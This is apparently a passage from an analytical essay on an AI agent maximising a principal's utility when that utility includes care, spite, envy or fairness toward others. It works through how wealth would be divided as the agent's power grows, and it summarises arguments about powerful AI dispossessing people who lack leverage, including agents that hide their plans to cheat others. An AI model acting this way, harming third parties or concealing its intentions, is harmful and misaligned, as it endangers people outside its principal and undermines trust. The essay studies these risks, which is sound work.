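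The algebra goes wrong when affection is too strong. If *a* and *b* are both 1, each person's utility must equal their own wellbeing plus the other's utility, and unless their wellbeing happens to sum to zero, no pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. With both factors at 2 there is a solution, but Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call it absurd:

U_A = −(w_A + 2w_B) / 3

The formula gives two people who adore each other higher utility the worse their lives are, so an agent that took it at face value would make both of them as miserable as it could. Ray and Vohra also give an example with two solutions. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, and the functions don't determine which.

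Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, rules out the absurd case by calculating utilities in rounds. Each person starts with their own payoff, then repeatedly revises their utility to reflect the other's. If both start at 1 and both factors are 2, their utilities go 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing, although the algebra gives −1. Jamison accepts a utility only if the rounds converge, which for two people means that *ab* must lie between −1 and 1. Heifetz and colleagues need only *ab* < 1 for their main results. Their condition allows a couple in which she loves him with a factor of 2 and he hates her with a factor of −1. The formula then gives an answer, but each round of revision moves further away from it.

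Jamison also points out an easy mistake. Someone who wants to give Alice a mild concern for Bob might define her utility as a weighted average of her own utility and his, say U_A = 0.9 U_A + 0.1 U_B. This equation simplifies to U_A = U_B, so an agent built to maximise Alice's utility would work entirely for Bob.

### Chains

With a third person, caring about wishes and caring about wellbeing lead to different choices. Say Alice cares about Bob's utility at 0.5, Bob cares about Carol's at 0.5, and Carol cares only about herself. Then U_B = w_B + 0.5 w_C, and

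U_A = w_A + 0.5 U_B = w_A + 0.5 w_B + 0.25 w_C

Alice's agent would give Carol's wellbeing a weight of 0.25 even if Alice had never heard of her. In a longer chain where every link was also 0.5, the weight would shrink quickly, and the sixth person after Alice would get 1/64.

If Alice's factor for Bob is 0.5 and Bob hates Carol, with a factor of −0.5, Carol's weight in Alice's function is −0.25. Alice's agent would then harm Carol to please Bob, even though Alice has nothing against her. The factors multiply, so if Alice also hated Bob, with a factor of −0.5, Carol's weight would be +0.25. Carol may be worst off if Bob loves her and Alice hates him, because Alice's agent would then harm her to hurt Bob. None of this happens if Alice cares only about people's wellbeing.

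For any number of people, put their wellbeing in a list *w*, their utilities in a list *u*, and all their caring factors in a square matrix C, where row *i*, column *j* holds person *i*'s factor for person *j* and the diagonal is zero. Then *u* = *w* + C*u*, and solving for *u* gives

*u* = (I − C)⁻¹*w* = *w* + C*w* + C²*w* + C³*w* + …

where I is the identity matrix. The term C*w* is people's concern for those they care about, C²*w* is their concern for those whom *those* people care about, and so on. The series converges whenever the spectral radius of C, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Roughly, each round of echoes must end up fainter than the one before. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses a related body of matrix theory to study when such a system gives every person a unique utility for each way of dividing up goods. One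 easy test is to add up each person's factors, ignoring their signs. If nobody's total reaches 1, the series converges.

This is a demanding condition in a large population. If *n* people all care about each other's utility with the same positive factor *c*, then *c* must be below 1/(*n* − 1), which for eight billion people is about one eight-billionth. That sounds like almost no concern at all, but the echoes add up. Solving the equations shows that each person weights anybody else's wellbeing, relative to their own, at

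*c* / (1 − (*n* − 2)*c*)

In a hamlet of eleven people, a factor of 0.05 produces a weight of 0.09, and a factor of 0.09 produces 0.47. As the factor approaches 0.1, the weight approaches 1, so people who each seem to care very little about one another end up nearly impartial. This result probably reflects the model more than it reflects real hamlets. An agent could also badly misjudge its principal, since mistaking a factor of 0.09 for 0.099 would almost double the weight.

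When Alice counts people's utilities, she favours those whom many others care about, because their wellbeing is counted in several people's utilities. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* has an example in which two parents consider splitting the cost of a toy that would be worth 10 to their child. Suppose each parent would pay 6 and counts the child's wellbeing fully but not the other parent's. Buying the toy would raise each parent's utility by 10 − 6 = 4, so the whole family wants it, although it would lower the family's total wellbeing by 2.

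Suppose Harriet is a friend of the family, with a caring factor of 0.5 for each of the three. If she cares about their wellbeing, the toy is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6 − 6) = −1 to her, and Robbie doesn't buy it. If she cares about their utilities, it is worth 0.5 × (10 + 4 + 4) = 9, and he does. In the second case, the child's wellbeing enters her utility function once directly and once through each parent, for a total weight of 1.5, which is more than she gives her own. A hermit she cared about equally would get a weight of only 0.5, because his wellbeing wouldn't also count through other people.

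### Wanting people to be well, or to get what they want

Economists call concern for someone's wellbeing paternalistic if it ignores what that person wants. Harriet's concern for her husband would be paternalistic if Robbie acted on it by blocking his Everest permit. Suppose the climb would lower his expected wellbeing by 3 units, he values reaching the summit at 5 apart from its effect on his wellbeing, and the factor Harriet applies to his wellbeing or utility is 0.5. The climb is then worth 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5 to her if she cares about his wellbeing, and 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1 if she cares about his utility.

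Harsanyi preferred to go by people's wishes. In a passage quoted by Heath (1988), his sympathetic observer must judge an action by the "attitudes, wants, desires, preferences of these people themselves", which Harsanyi connects with treating people as you would want them to treat you. But this is a rule for moral judgement, and Alice's utility function need not follow it. She may not even care about Bob's wellbeing as a whole. Her function could contain a factor for just one thing about him, such as whether he stays sober or holds the right religion. An inquisitor might have a very large factor for the souls of heretics. He could sincerely say he acted for their sake, but an agent that maximised his utility would be terrible for them.

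### Warm glow

Alice might also enjoy giving, whatever it does for Bob. The economist James Andreoni called this satisfaction a warm glow, and his distinction has reached some unlikely fields. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012), a paper on sharing wireless channels, describes it as the difference between satisfaction from the benefit of others and "satisfaction from being good". If *t* is the amount that Alice gives, a simple version is

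U_A = w_A + *a* w_B + *g t*

Becker's example of a husband who gives money to his wife helps distinguish concern for another person from pleasure in giving. When some of the husband's income is transferred to his wife, he cuts his gift by the same amount, because he cares only about how much she has. If he enjoyed the giving itself, he would cut his gift by less, because he gets no pleasure from income that reaches her without his giving it.

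If Alice gets a warm glow from helping Bob but has no direct concern for him (*g* is positive and *a* is zero), Robbie gains nothing by quietly ending Bob's poverty. He would do better to keep Bob poor enough to need help, so that Alice can keep giving it.

Direct concern for another person is easily mistaken for a warm glow. Harsanyi points out that people are pleased when their team wins because they already wanted it to win. Alice's pleasure in giving to Bob could likewise come from wanting him to do well. If so, she would have been just as pleased if someone else had helped him, and a utility function with a separate term for giving would misdescribe her preferences.

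Alice's concern for others may also vary. In the wireless paper, altruism changes with what other people do. Jamison describes a model by the economist David Levine in which how much a player cares about others depends on how much they care about that player. Under such a rule, Bob's feelings about Alice would matter to her agent after all.

### Fairness

Some people object to unequal shares. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this, which for two people with money payoffs x_A and x_B is

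U_A = x_A − α max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β max(x_A − x_B, 0)

Alice loses α units of utility for every dollar she is behind Bob and β for every dollar she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.3, her utility is 0.7 x_A + 0.3 x_B when she is ahead and 1.8 x_A − 0.8 x_B when she is behind. The weight on Bob's money, x_B, is therefore positive when she is richer than he is and negative when she is poorer. Even when she is ahead, she would not give him a dollar, because losing it lowers her utility by 0.7 and his gaining it raises her utility by only 0.3. She would give it only if β were above a half.

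In this formula, each person compares other people's positions only with their own. If Harriet minded that one neighbour had far more water than another, her utility function would need another term for inequality between them. Russell allows for people who would reduce total wellbeing to avoid severe inequality, and for people who would prefer that nobody had preferences about inequality.

### Commitment

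In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen described a motive that none of these terms captures, which he called commitment and distinguished from sympathy. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick and you try to stop it, you are acting from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off than another would.

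Much of this fits easily once utility is separate from wellbeing. Alice's effort to stop the torture lowers w_A, but if her function also has a term for torture, it can raise U_A. Isaac (1997), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, defends extending utility functions in this way. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, go further and write down a utility function for someone who is partly selfish and partly guided by what would be right if everybody did it. If π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from doing *x* when the other person does *y*, this person maximises

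(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*)

An agent is purely selfish when κ is 0, and chooses as though the other person would make the same choice when κ is 1. Alger and Weibull show that such preferences can survive evolution when people can't observe each other's preferences.

Absolute rules are harder to write into a utility function. If Alice refuses ever to lie, a designer could subtract 100 from her utility for every lie, but the agent would then lie for a gain of 101. An infinite penalty breaks another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, continuity, which requires that a small enough chance of a bad outcome can be worth taking for a better one. Almost any action carries some tiny chance of leading to a lie, so an agent with an infinite penalty would choose almost entirely by how likely each action was to lead to one.

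Manners are also hard to capture in a utility function. In a later example of Sen's, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl, though they would have taken one if there had been two. No ranking of "apple" and "no apple" fits both choices, but a ranking that counts "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome does. Almost any pattern of choices can be made to fit a ranking by redescribing the outcomes in this way. But the more finely a designer has to divide outcomes to fit Alice's past choices, the less the agent can learn from the function about what she would want in a new situation, which is where the agent needs it. Isaac concedes that morality can make behaviour inconsistent when a person's goals or rules do not fit together, though he adds that some apparent inconsistencies may come from how economists interpret behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that human motivation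 cannot be entirely reduced to preferences or a utility function, because people also act on reasons and on concepts that guide how they judge a choice. Someone who refuses to be rude has to recognise what counts as rude, and a penalty for rudeness does not help an agent do that.

It also matters whether the utility function counts only the person's own actions. Alice's rule may be that *she* does not lie. If Robbie lies for her, she has kept her rule, and if her utility function has a term only for her own lies, his lie would not lower her utility. The Harriet who would never consider sabotaging an aircraft may have a function like this. Her restraint protected the passengers as long as she had to do everything herself. To protect them from Robbie, her function would have to count what he does on her behalf.

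### Envy and pride

Russell thinks that hostile preferences are more common than people expect, and that they come more from envy and pride than from sadism. He tells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who visited Bangladesh after a flood and met a farmer who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children. When Sachs said that he must be terribly sad, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

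Envy and pride both concern the difference between two people's wellbeing. With E for Alice's envy and P for her pride, and C for her caring factor, Russell writes

U_A = w_A + C w_B − E (w_B − w_A) + P (w_A − w_B)

and collects the terms:

U_A = (1 + E + P) w_A + (C − E − P) w_B

Envy and pride are subtracted from the caring factor, so they act on Bob just as malice would. An Alice who cares about Bob at 0.3 and has 0.2 each of envy and pride has the function 1.4 w_A − 0.1 w_B. She does care about him, but on balance she is better off when he is worse off. (This also makes envy hard to tell from indifference in her behaviour.)

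A factor of −0.1 may do little harm when hurting people requires a large sacrifice. In the money-burning game that Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes, a player can pay $1 to destroy $5 of a partner's income. If dollars stand in for wellbeing, this Alice would lose 1.4 units of utility and gain 0.5, so she would leave Bob's money alone. If destroying the $5 cost her only 30 cents, she would lose 0.42 and gain 0.5, so she would destroy it. A more capable agent could find ways to hurt Bob that require less sacrifice.

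Russell calls his formula somewhat oversimplified, because people usually envy what they can see, such as status and possessions, and don't notice the long hours behind them. Robbie might then satisfy Alice by persuading Bob to keep his new car in the garage, which is much better for Bob than having it stolen. A painless solution is harder to find for what the economist Fred Hirsch called "positional goods", which people value partly because others have less of them, such as an Olympic medal. If Alice wants to rank above Bob, any improvement in her position worsens his.

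### Leaving the hostile part out

In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi argues that hostile preferences should be ignored. In his view, we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and no amount of goodwill to one person can oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Someone who wishes others ill is still a member of the moral community, he says, but the hostile part of their personality is excluded from it and has no claim to be considered.

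Russell is willing to let designers cautiously bias the agent in this way, at least against sadism and malice. He hesitates over envy and pride because they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in milder forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. He also notes that the desire for revenge discourages bad behaviour, though he thinks a policy of deterrence and prevention could do this equally well.

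Both discuss how to add up the preferences of many people. For an agent with one principal, the exclusion changes the agent's purpose. For the Alice whose utility function is 1.4 w_A − 0.1 w_B, a plan that raises her wellbeing by 1 and lowers Bob's by 5 is worth 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9, so an agent maximising that function would carry it out. With envy and pride removed, her function is w_A + 0.3 w_B and the plan is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent would refuse. Bob is safer, but the agent no longer simply maximises Alice's utility, so the containment argument's conclusion that she would lose nothing by her own utility function does not apply to this agent.

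A designer who could not separate Alice's envy from her concern might instead raise any negative factor to zero. That would remove her reason to hurt Bob for its own sake, but the plan would still be worth 1.4 to her, so the agent would carry it out. To protect Bob, the designer would have to use the factor of 0.3 that remains when Alice's envy is removed, which requires knowing that her concern for him exists.

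If Alice agrees with Harsanyi that malicious preferences should not count, excluding them changes nothing. She already wants Bob to have what he wants, except where he wants Carol to suffer. An agent that maximised her utility would therefore not harm Carol on Bob's behalf, without any adjustment to her utility function.

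## How much others would receive as the agent's power grows

How Robbie would divide a fortune between Harriet and a neighbour depends on her caring factor for the neighbour and on how quickly she thinks extra wealth stops improving each of their lives. The second becomes more important as Robbie gets better at producing wealth.

Suppose she has ten neighbours and a factor of 0.1 for each, and Robbie has a stock of wealth to divide among the eleven of them. Robbie puts each unit wherever it adds most to her utility. If a term in her function is linear, the thousandth unit adds as much as the first. If it is logarithmic, every doubling adds the same amount, so one more unit is worth 1/*x* in the hands of somebody who already has *x*. (The logarithm was Bernoulli's own suggestion for money.) Her interest in herself and her concern for the neighbours can each take either form, which gives four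 cases:

| Her interest in herself | Her concern for each neighbour | Neighbours' share of 10 units | Neighbours' share of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 50% | 50% |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 10% | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0 | 99% |

The factor is 0.1 in every row.

When everything is linear, a unit is worth 1 in Harriet's hands and 0.1 in a neighbour's, so Robbie gives her every unit, however many there are. She would still get everything if the factor were 0.99 or if she had ten thousand neighbours, because Robbie compares her with each neighbour separately and doesn't add their factors together. If one neighbour's factor were 1.01, that neighbour would get everything instead.

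When everything is logarithmic, the next unit is worth 1/*x*₀ to Harriet if she has *x*₀, and *a*/*x* in the hands of a neighbour who has *x*, where *a* is her factor for him. Robbie moves wealth around until these are equal, which leaves each neighbour with *a* times what she has. If S is the sum of all her factors, other people together get

S / (1 + S)

Ten factors of 0.1 add up to 1, so the neighbours get half. If Robbie doubles the total, everybody's wealth doubles.

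In the third row, a unit is always worth 1 to Harriet, so Robbie gives each neighbour 0.1 of a unit and then gives her everything beyond the first whole unit. If there were less than one unit to divide, the neighbours would get all of it, so this Harriet gives away the largest share when she is poor. The fixed amount could be enough to live on comfortably. If it were $20,000 a year for each of eight billion people, Robbie would spend $160 trillion a year on them before spending anything on Harriet, but that amount would never increase, however much more he had to divide.

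The fourth row shows the opposite. Harriet keeps ten units, at which point another unit is worth only 0.1 to her, and all further growth goes to the neighbours. But all ten neighbours share it only if her factors for them are exactly equal, or if she separately wants fairness. If her factor for one of them were slightly higher, at 0.11, he would get everything beyond her first nine units, approximately, and the other nine neighbours would get nothing.

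Other curves are possible. Suppose the value of another unit falls as 1/*x*₀^η for Harriet and as *a*/*x*^θ for everyone else, taken as a group. Robbie equalises the two, so

*x* = *a*^(1/θ) × *x*₀^(η/θ)

If η is larger than θ, her interest in herself fades faster than her concern for others, and their share approaches 100 percent as wealth grows, however small *a* is. A smaller *a* raises the amount of wealth needed before others receive most of it. With η = 2, θ = 1 and *a* = 0.001, others get about 1 percent of ten units, half of two thousand, and 99 percent of ten million. If η is smaller than θ, their share approaches zero as wealth grows, however large *a* is.

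### Small weights, many people

In the logarithmic case, other people would receive a lot even if Harriet gave each of them very little weight. If her factor for each of eight billion other people were one billionth, S would be 8 and they would get eight-ninths of everything. Out of $900 trillion a year, Harriet would keep $100 trillion, a billion times as much as anyone else, and each other person would get $100,000, so hardly anyone would go hungry.

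Some of this kindness arises because the logarithm falls without limit near zero. This makes it infinitely bad for even one stranger to have nothing, which isn't how most people feel about strangers. Suppose each person's wellbeing is ln(1 + *x*) instead, with *x* in thousands of dollars a year. A stranger's first thousand is then worth only a billionth of Harriet's first thousand, and Robbie gives strangers nothing until she is spending a trillion dollars a year. If Robbie has $900 trillion to divide, this change hardly matters, and strangers still get almost $100,000 each. If Robbie has $900 billion, they get nothing, whereas they would have got $100 each under the plain logarithm. So a tiny factor might be worth a great deal to strangers if Robbie ran most of the world's economy, but nothing if Robbie only made Harriet the richest person alive.

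Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues against the view that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, the same fraction that $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Yudkowsky says Arnault will not send you $77, because being able to afford a gift does not make him want to give it. Yudkowsky is writing about machines that care nothing for people, and strangers for whom Harriet's factor is exactly zero would be in the same position. If her terms are all logarithmic, however, a total weight of half a billionth is enough to preserve the Earth's sunlight, while if they are all linear, no weight below 1 is enough.

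### Whether selfish wants run out

Optimists about a very rich future often have the fourth case in mind. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will end up aiming at what is good, argues that selfish wants are usually satisfied quickly, while altruistic ones are satisfied slowly or never. Somebody who becomes millions of times richer will therefore reach a point where she gains more by spending the next dollar on her altruistic wants than on her selfish ones. From then on, almost all of her new wealth goes to the altruistic wants, even if they are weak.

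Forethought accepts that the surplus would go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, but doubts that these would be altruistic. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more and more copies of themselves to enjoy it. They might collect galaxies, or build shrines to themselves. The essay's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people whose wants are roughly linear as they are among people in general. If 1 percent of all people are altruists, about nine in ten people with roughly linear wants would want something else.

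Sceptics also point out that people in rich countries have many times their ancestors' income but don't obviously give away a larger fraction of it. Forethought notes that billionaires' giving is modest too. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the person in the example above, who gives away 99 percent of ten million units, gives away only 1 percent of ten units. Nobody has yet been rich enough to test properly whether people become that generous. Still, anyone who expects them to has to explain roughly how much wealth it would take, and why that much.

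Altruistic wants may also not be linear. Helping a second village is worth as much as helping the first, but the number of villages that need help is limited. Once all eight billion people are comfortable, another dollar does little for any of them, so Harriet's desire to spend more on them levels off, as does her desire to spend more on her own comfort. Her altruism stays linear only if she wants something beyond their comfort, such as the creation of many more happy people. Most of the surplus would then go to people who don't exist yet, and her present neighbours would receive a small share, though it might still be a large amount.

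The same arithmetic applies to spite. Suppose Harriet has a grudge, and each unit Robbie spends on ruining her enemy's life adds 0.001 to her utility, however much he has already spent. Her utility from what she keeps for herself is logarithmic. She then keeps the first thousand units, and Robbie spends the rest on the grudge. While she has less than a thousand units, he spends nothing on it, so nobody would notice that she had it.

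Growth may never satisfy a desire for status. In the second row of the table, the neighbours get half. Suppose Harriet also wants to be ahead of them, so that her utility includes an extra term, half the logarithm of the ratio of her wealth to the geometric mean of theirs. This shifts a weight of 0.5 from the neighbours to her, and their share drops to a quarter. With a weight of 1 on status, they would get nothing. Making everyone richer by the same factor doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same. Forethought gives the example of a person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival. If the rival feels the same way and also has an agent, the two could use up much of the universe.

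The sums over many people also assume that Harriet cares about each person separately. Warm glow depends instead on how much she gives. If she gets *g* times the logarithm of that amount, and her interest in herself is logarithmic too, she gives away *g*/(1 + *g*) of her wealth. With *g* at 0.05, this is a little under 5 percent, whether ten people need it or eight billion do. Direct concern with a weight of 0.1 per person would have given half her wealth to ten people, or ten-elevenths to a hundred. Concern for the recipients can also fail to grow with their number, if Harriet cares about "the poor" as a single item with a single weight. In the earlier example, weights of a billionth each led to eight-ninths of her wealth going to others only because Robbie added them up over eight billion people. An agent could not do this for a person whose sympathy does not add up in this way.

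Her concern may also stop at the people she knows. Say she has 150 friends, relations and colleagues, with a factor of 0.1 for each and zero for everybody else. If everything is logarithmic, S is 15 and she keeps only a sixteenth of the total. The rest goes to those 150 people, and eight billion others get nothing. If she cares about what her friends want, and not only about how well they live, some of it may reach their friends through the chains of concern described earlier. Otherwise, a stranger would do far better under the Harriet who keeps a ninth for herself and has a factor of a billionth for everyone else.

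### Concern that lasts while it pays

Instrumental concern tends to shrink as the agent grows more powerful. Game theorists study it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two parties choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They get R each if both cooperate and P each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets T and the victim gets the least. Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and nothing for the victim. In a single round, cheating pays whatever the other side does. If the game goes on indefinitely, and one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, Robbie has to set the 2 extra units now against a loss of 2 in every later round. Let δ be what a unit in the next round is worth now. Cooperating pays if

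δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and cheating is worth 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, so an entirely selfish Harriet would want Robbie to treat her neighbours well.

This assumes that the neighbours can retaliate by refusing to cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that they still can after Robbie cheats them, and suppose that if they can't, Robbie goes on collecting 5 every round. The left side of the condition becomes *q* × δ. With *q* at 0.6, cheating is worth 28.4, which is still less than 30. With *q* at 0.5, it is worth 32, so Robbie cheats. Harriet is just as patient and likes her neighbours no less, but Robbie now cheats them because they are less likely to be able to retaliate.

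Harriet's concern for her neighbours can take the place of the threat of retaliation. Suppose she also values whatever they get, at a factor of 0.5. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5 a round to her, mutual cheating is worth 1.5, and exploiting them is still worth 5, because they get nothing. The threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.14, so at δ = 0.9 a 16 percent chance of retaliation is enough. If her factor were above two-thirds, she would cooperate even with people who could not retaliate. A factor below 1 helps here, unlike in the first row of the table, because cheating takes 3 from the neighbours and gives Harriet only 2. An agent that could gain the full 3 would take it at any factor below 1.

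In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described a character called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever he would benefit. Hobbes replied that nobody survives without allies, and that a promise-breaker can keep allies only if they misjudge him, which it would be foolish to rely on. The philosopher David Gauthier developed this reply in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that people can partly see one another's characters, so those who cheat whenever they would benefit miss out on agreements open to people who keep their word with anyone they expect to do the same. In the game above, a would-be cheat whom the neighbours see through with probability *d* can expect 5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d*, which is less than the 3 from honest cooperation if *d* is above 0.5.

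Neither reply gives a very capable agent much reason for restraint. Hobbes assumes that everybody needs confederates, but Harriet may not need any if Robbie can feed and defend her. Gauthier's reply works only if *d* is high, and an agent that hides its plans well lowers it. *d* could also rise if Robbie's design were open to inspection and the neighbours could understand it. Gauthier accepted that a morality founded on mutual advantage does not extend to those who have nothing to offer.

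A powerful agent could gain more by taking people's land than by trading with them, even if everybody has something to offer, as economists may argue. By the law of comparative advantage, a country that is better at producing everything still gains from trade with one that is worse. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If they specialise and trade, they need 25 and 45. But in both cases the Sylvanians go on living in Sylvania. Yudkowsky points out that someone's labour can be worth less than the land they live on, and that it wasn't always profitable to go on feeding horses once there were cars.

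*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models when a weaker party's usefulness is enough to secure what it needs. Most of the paper is about people bargaining with AI systems that have their own goals, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it. On that reading, the model applies to Harriet and her neighbours. Let θ be the fraction of Robbie's output that it could produce without the neighbours. If Harriet doesn't care about them, the most she would give up for their help is the remaining fraction, 1 − θ. Suppose they need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before Robbie existed. They can bargain for it only while Robbie depends on them for more than a tenth of its output, which means θ must be below 0.9. Making Robbie more powerful doesn't change this condition, because extra power raises what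 Robbie can do with and without the neighbours in the same proportion.

The neighbours can also threaten to do damage. If they could destroy a tenth of Robbie's output, their leverage at θ = 0.95 would be 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, and they could again obtain a tenth of the resources. But this threat weakens if Robbie's power grows and their capacity for damage doesn't. If output grew tenfold, they could destroy only 1 percent of it, and their leverage would be 0.06, which isn't enough to obtain that tenth. Being useful also protects the neighbours only if they act together. Mohseni shows that if Robbie can get the same help from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal.

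Once the neighbours have no leverage, what they receive depends on how much Harriet cares about them directly, and Mohseni finds that the amount of concern required may keep rising. In the model, each unit of resources produces κ units of the stronger party's own goal, while the weaker party's payoff levels off. In terms of the caring factor, the neighbours can keep their tenth only if Harriet's factor for them is at least 0.1κ/0.63, where 0.63 is their payoff before Robbie. That is 1.6 when κ is 10, and 158 when κ is 1,000. In the third row of the table, where growth meant more wealth, the neighbours' amount stayed fixed. Here growth means that Robbie can do more for Harriet with every acre, so she gives up more of her own goal for each acre she leaves to the neighbours.

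Mohseni calls the assumption behind this "insatiable goals" and acknowledges that it may be false. If Harriet's own wants level off, so does the amount of concern she needs to have for her neighbours. It also stays bounded if their land becomes more productive as fast as hers. And if Robbie can get everything she wants without using anything of theirs, they lose nothing when it stops needing them. That is more likely if she wants to collect paintings, for example, than if she wants more of everything, which would eventually include the farmland.

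### When the neighbours have an agent too

The neighbours might build an agent of their own and have it bargain with Robbie. In the standard model, which John Nash published in 1950, the agents choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, meaning what each would get if the talks failed. If each side's utility is linear in what it receives, each gets its fallback plus half of whatever is left. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and the neighbours had 30 before Robbie arrived. If the talks fail, Robbie will outbid them for land and energy, leaving them with 10 and Harriet with 80. The deal then gives her 85 and them 15. They would be right to accept, since 15 is more than 10, but it is half of what they used to have. Mohseni's general point is that bargaining guarantees people only their fallback, which a stronger party can push below what they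 had before the two met.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which connects bargaining theory with machine learning, notes that designers of such agents have to specify a fallback for each side and usually do so only implicitly. The split also depends on the bargaining rule. If one side's utility is linear in its share of a pie and the other's is the square root of its share, Nash's rule gives the second side a third of the pie. A rule that gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum possible gain would give the second side 38 percent. Under either rule, the side whose wants are satisfied sooner gets less than half. When the sides take turns making offers, patience also matters. In a drought, neighbours who need water this week would be badly placed to hold out for a better offer.

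Forethought suggests that timing could work in the neighbours' favour. Many people have some wants that are quickly satisfied and others that never are. If they all bargained today, they might be content with satisfying the first kind, leaving plenty for everybody else. Once they were rich, they would have only the insatiable wants left to bargain over, and pursuing those takes a lot of resources. So the neighbours would do best to settle with Harriet early, while Robbie still needs them and she still has ordinary things to want. The settlement might not last, though, because of the usual problem Mohseni describes: a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms.

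Trade might also help people whom Harriet doesn't care about, if someone else does. Forethought expects that a minority who care about the welfare of digital minds could get large improvements from an indifferent majority in exchange for little. But under a single all-powerful principal, the minority would have nothing to offer. Caring about others also exposes a person to threats. In Forethought's example, Bob minds a great deal about cruelty to animals, so Alice can extract concessions from him by threatening to mistreat some. If Harriet were kind, anyone who wanted something from her could threaten her neighbours in the same way, which they would have no reason to do if she were indifferent to them.

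The two sides could share one agent instead of bargaining through two. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how a machine should weigh the interests of people who build it together but disagree about the facts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the answer with a cake. Alice and Bob each get 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If their robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

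Critch and Russell prove that if a plan cannot be improved for one principal without making it worse for another, it must give each principal a starting weight and then multiply that weight by the probability the principal assigned to what the agent went on to observe. If the principals agree about the probabilities, their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem on combining people's utilities. If they disagree, the better forecaster gains weight relative to the other. Suppose Harriet and a neighbour start with equal weights, and he accepts this arrangement because he expects to be the better forecaster. She then gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten events that happen, while he gives 0.6. Her weight is now 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times his.

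Critch hoped that agents of this sort would make sharing attractive enough to prevent an arms race, in which countries rush to build separate agents and have less time to make them safe. The risk of such a race gives each side a reason to offer the other some weight at the start, as long as the other could build its own agent. If a neighbour couldn't build one and Harriet didn't care about them, their weight might start at zero, and good predictions would never raise it.

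## Whether the agent would learn the concern from the person's behaviour

So far Robbie has known Harriet's caring factors exactly. In practice nobody, including Harriet, could write them down for him, so he would have to estimate them, largely from what she does. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from the behaviour it produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour that earns it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recounts that in the late 1990s he wanted to train simulated cockroaches to run like real ones. He didn't know what reward the real ones were pursuing, and realised he needed to work it out from how they ran.

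To infer a person's utility function from their behaviour, an agent can start with a list of candidate functions and give each a prior probability. For each candidate, it calculates how likely a person with that function would be to do what this person did. It then multiplies each prior by that likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This raises the probability of candidates that made the behaviour relatively likely and lowers the probability of the others. The agent uses the new probabilities as its priors for the next observation.

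The likelihoods depend on how reliably people choose what they prefer. If Robbie assumed that Harriet always chose her best option, a single slip would rule out her true utility function for good. Many researchers therefore use a rule called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise. It makes the probability of a choice *c* depend on its expected utility:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × EU(*c*))

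A high β means she nearly always picks the better option, and a β of zero means she picks at random. Suppose a Harriet who cares values helping a stranger at 1 more than walking on, and a Harriet who doesn't care values it at 1 less. If β is 1, the Harriet who cares helps 73 percent of the time and the other helps 27 percent of the time, so seeing her help is good evidence that she cares. If β is 0.1, the figures are 52.5 and 47.5 percent, so seeing her help is hardly evidence.

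### A lost wallet

Say Harriet finds a wallet full of cash and returns it. Robbie has two candidates: either she cares about the owner, or she cares only about her reputation. He gives each a probability of 0.5. If somebody was watching, he thinks she would return the wallet with probability 0.9 if she cares and 0.8 if she only wants to look honest. His probability that she cares is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

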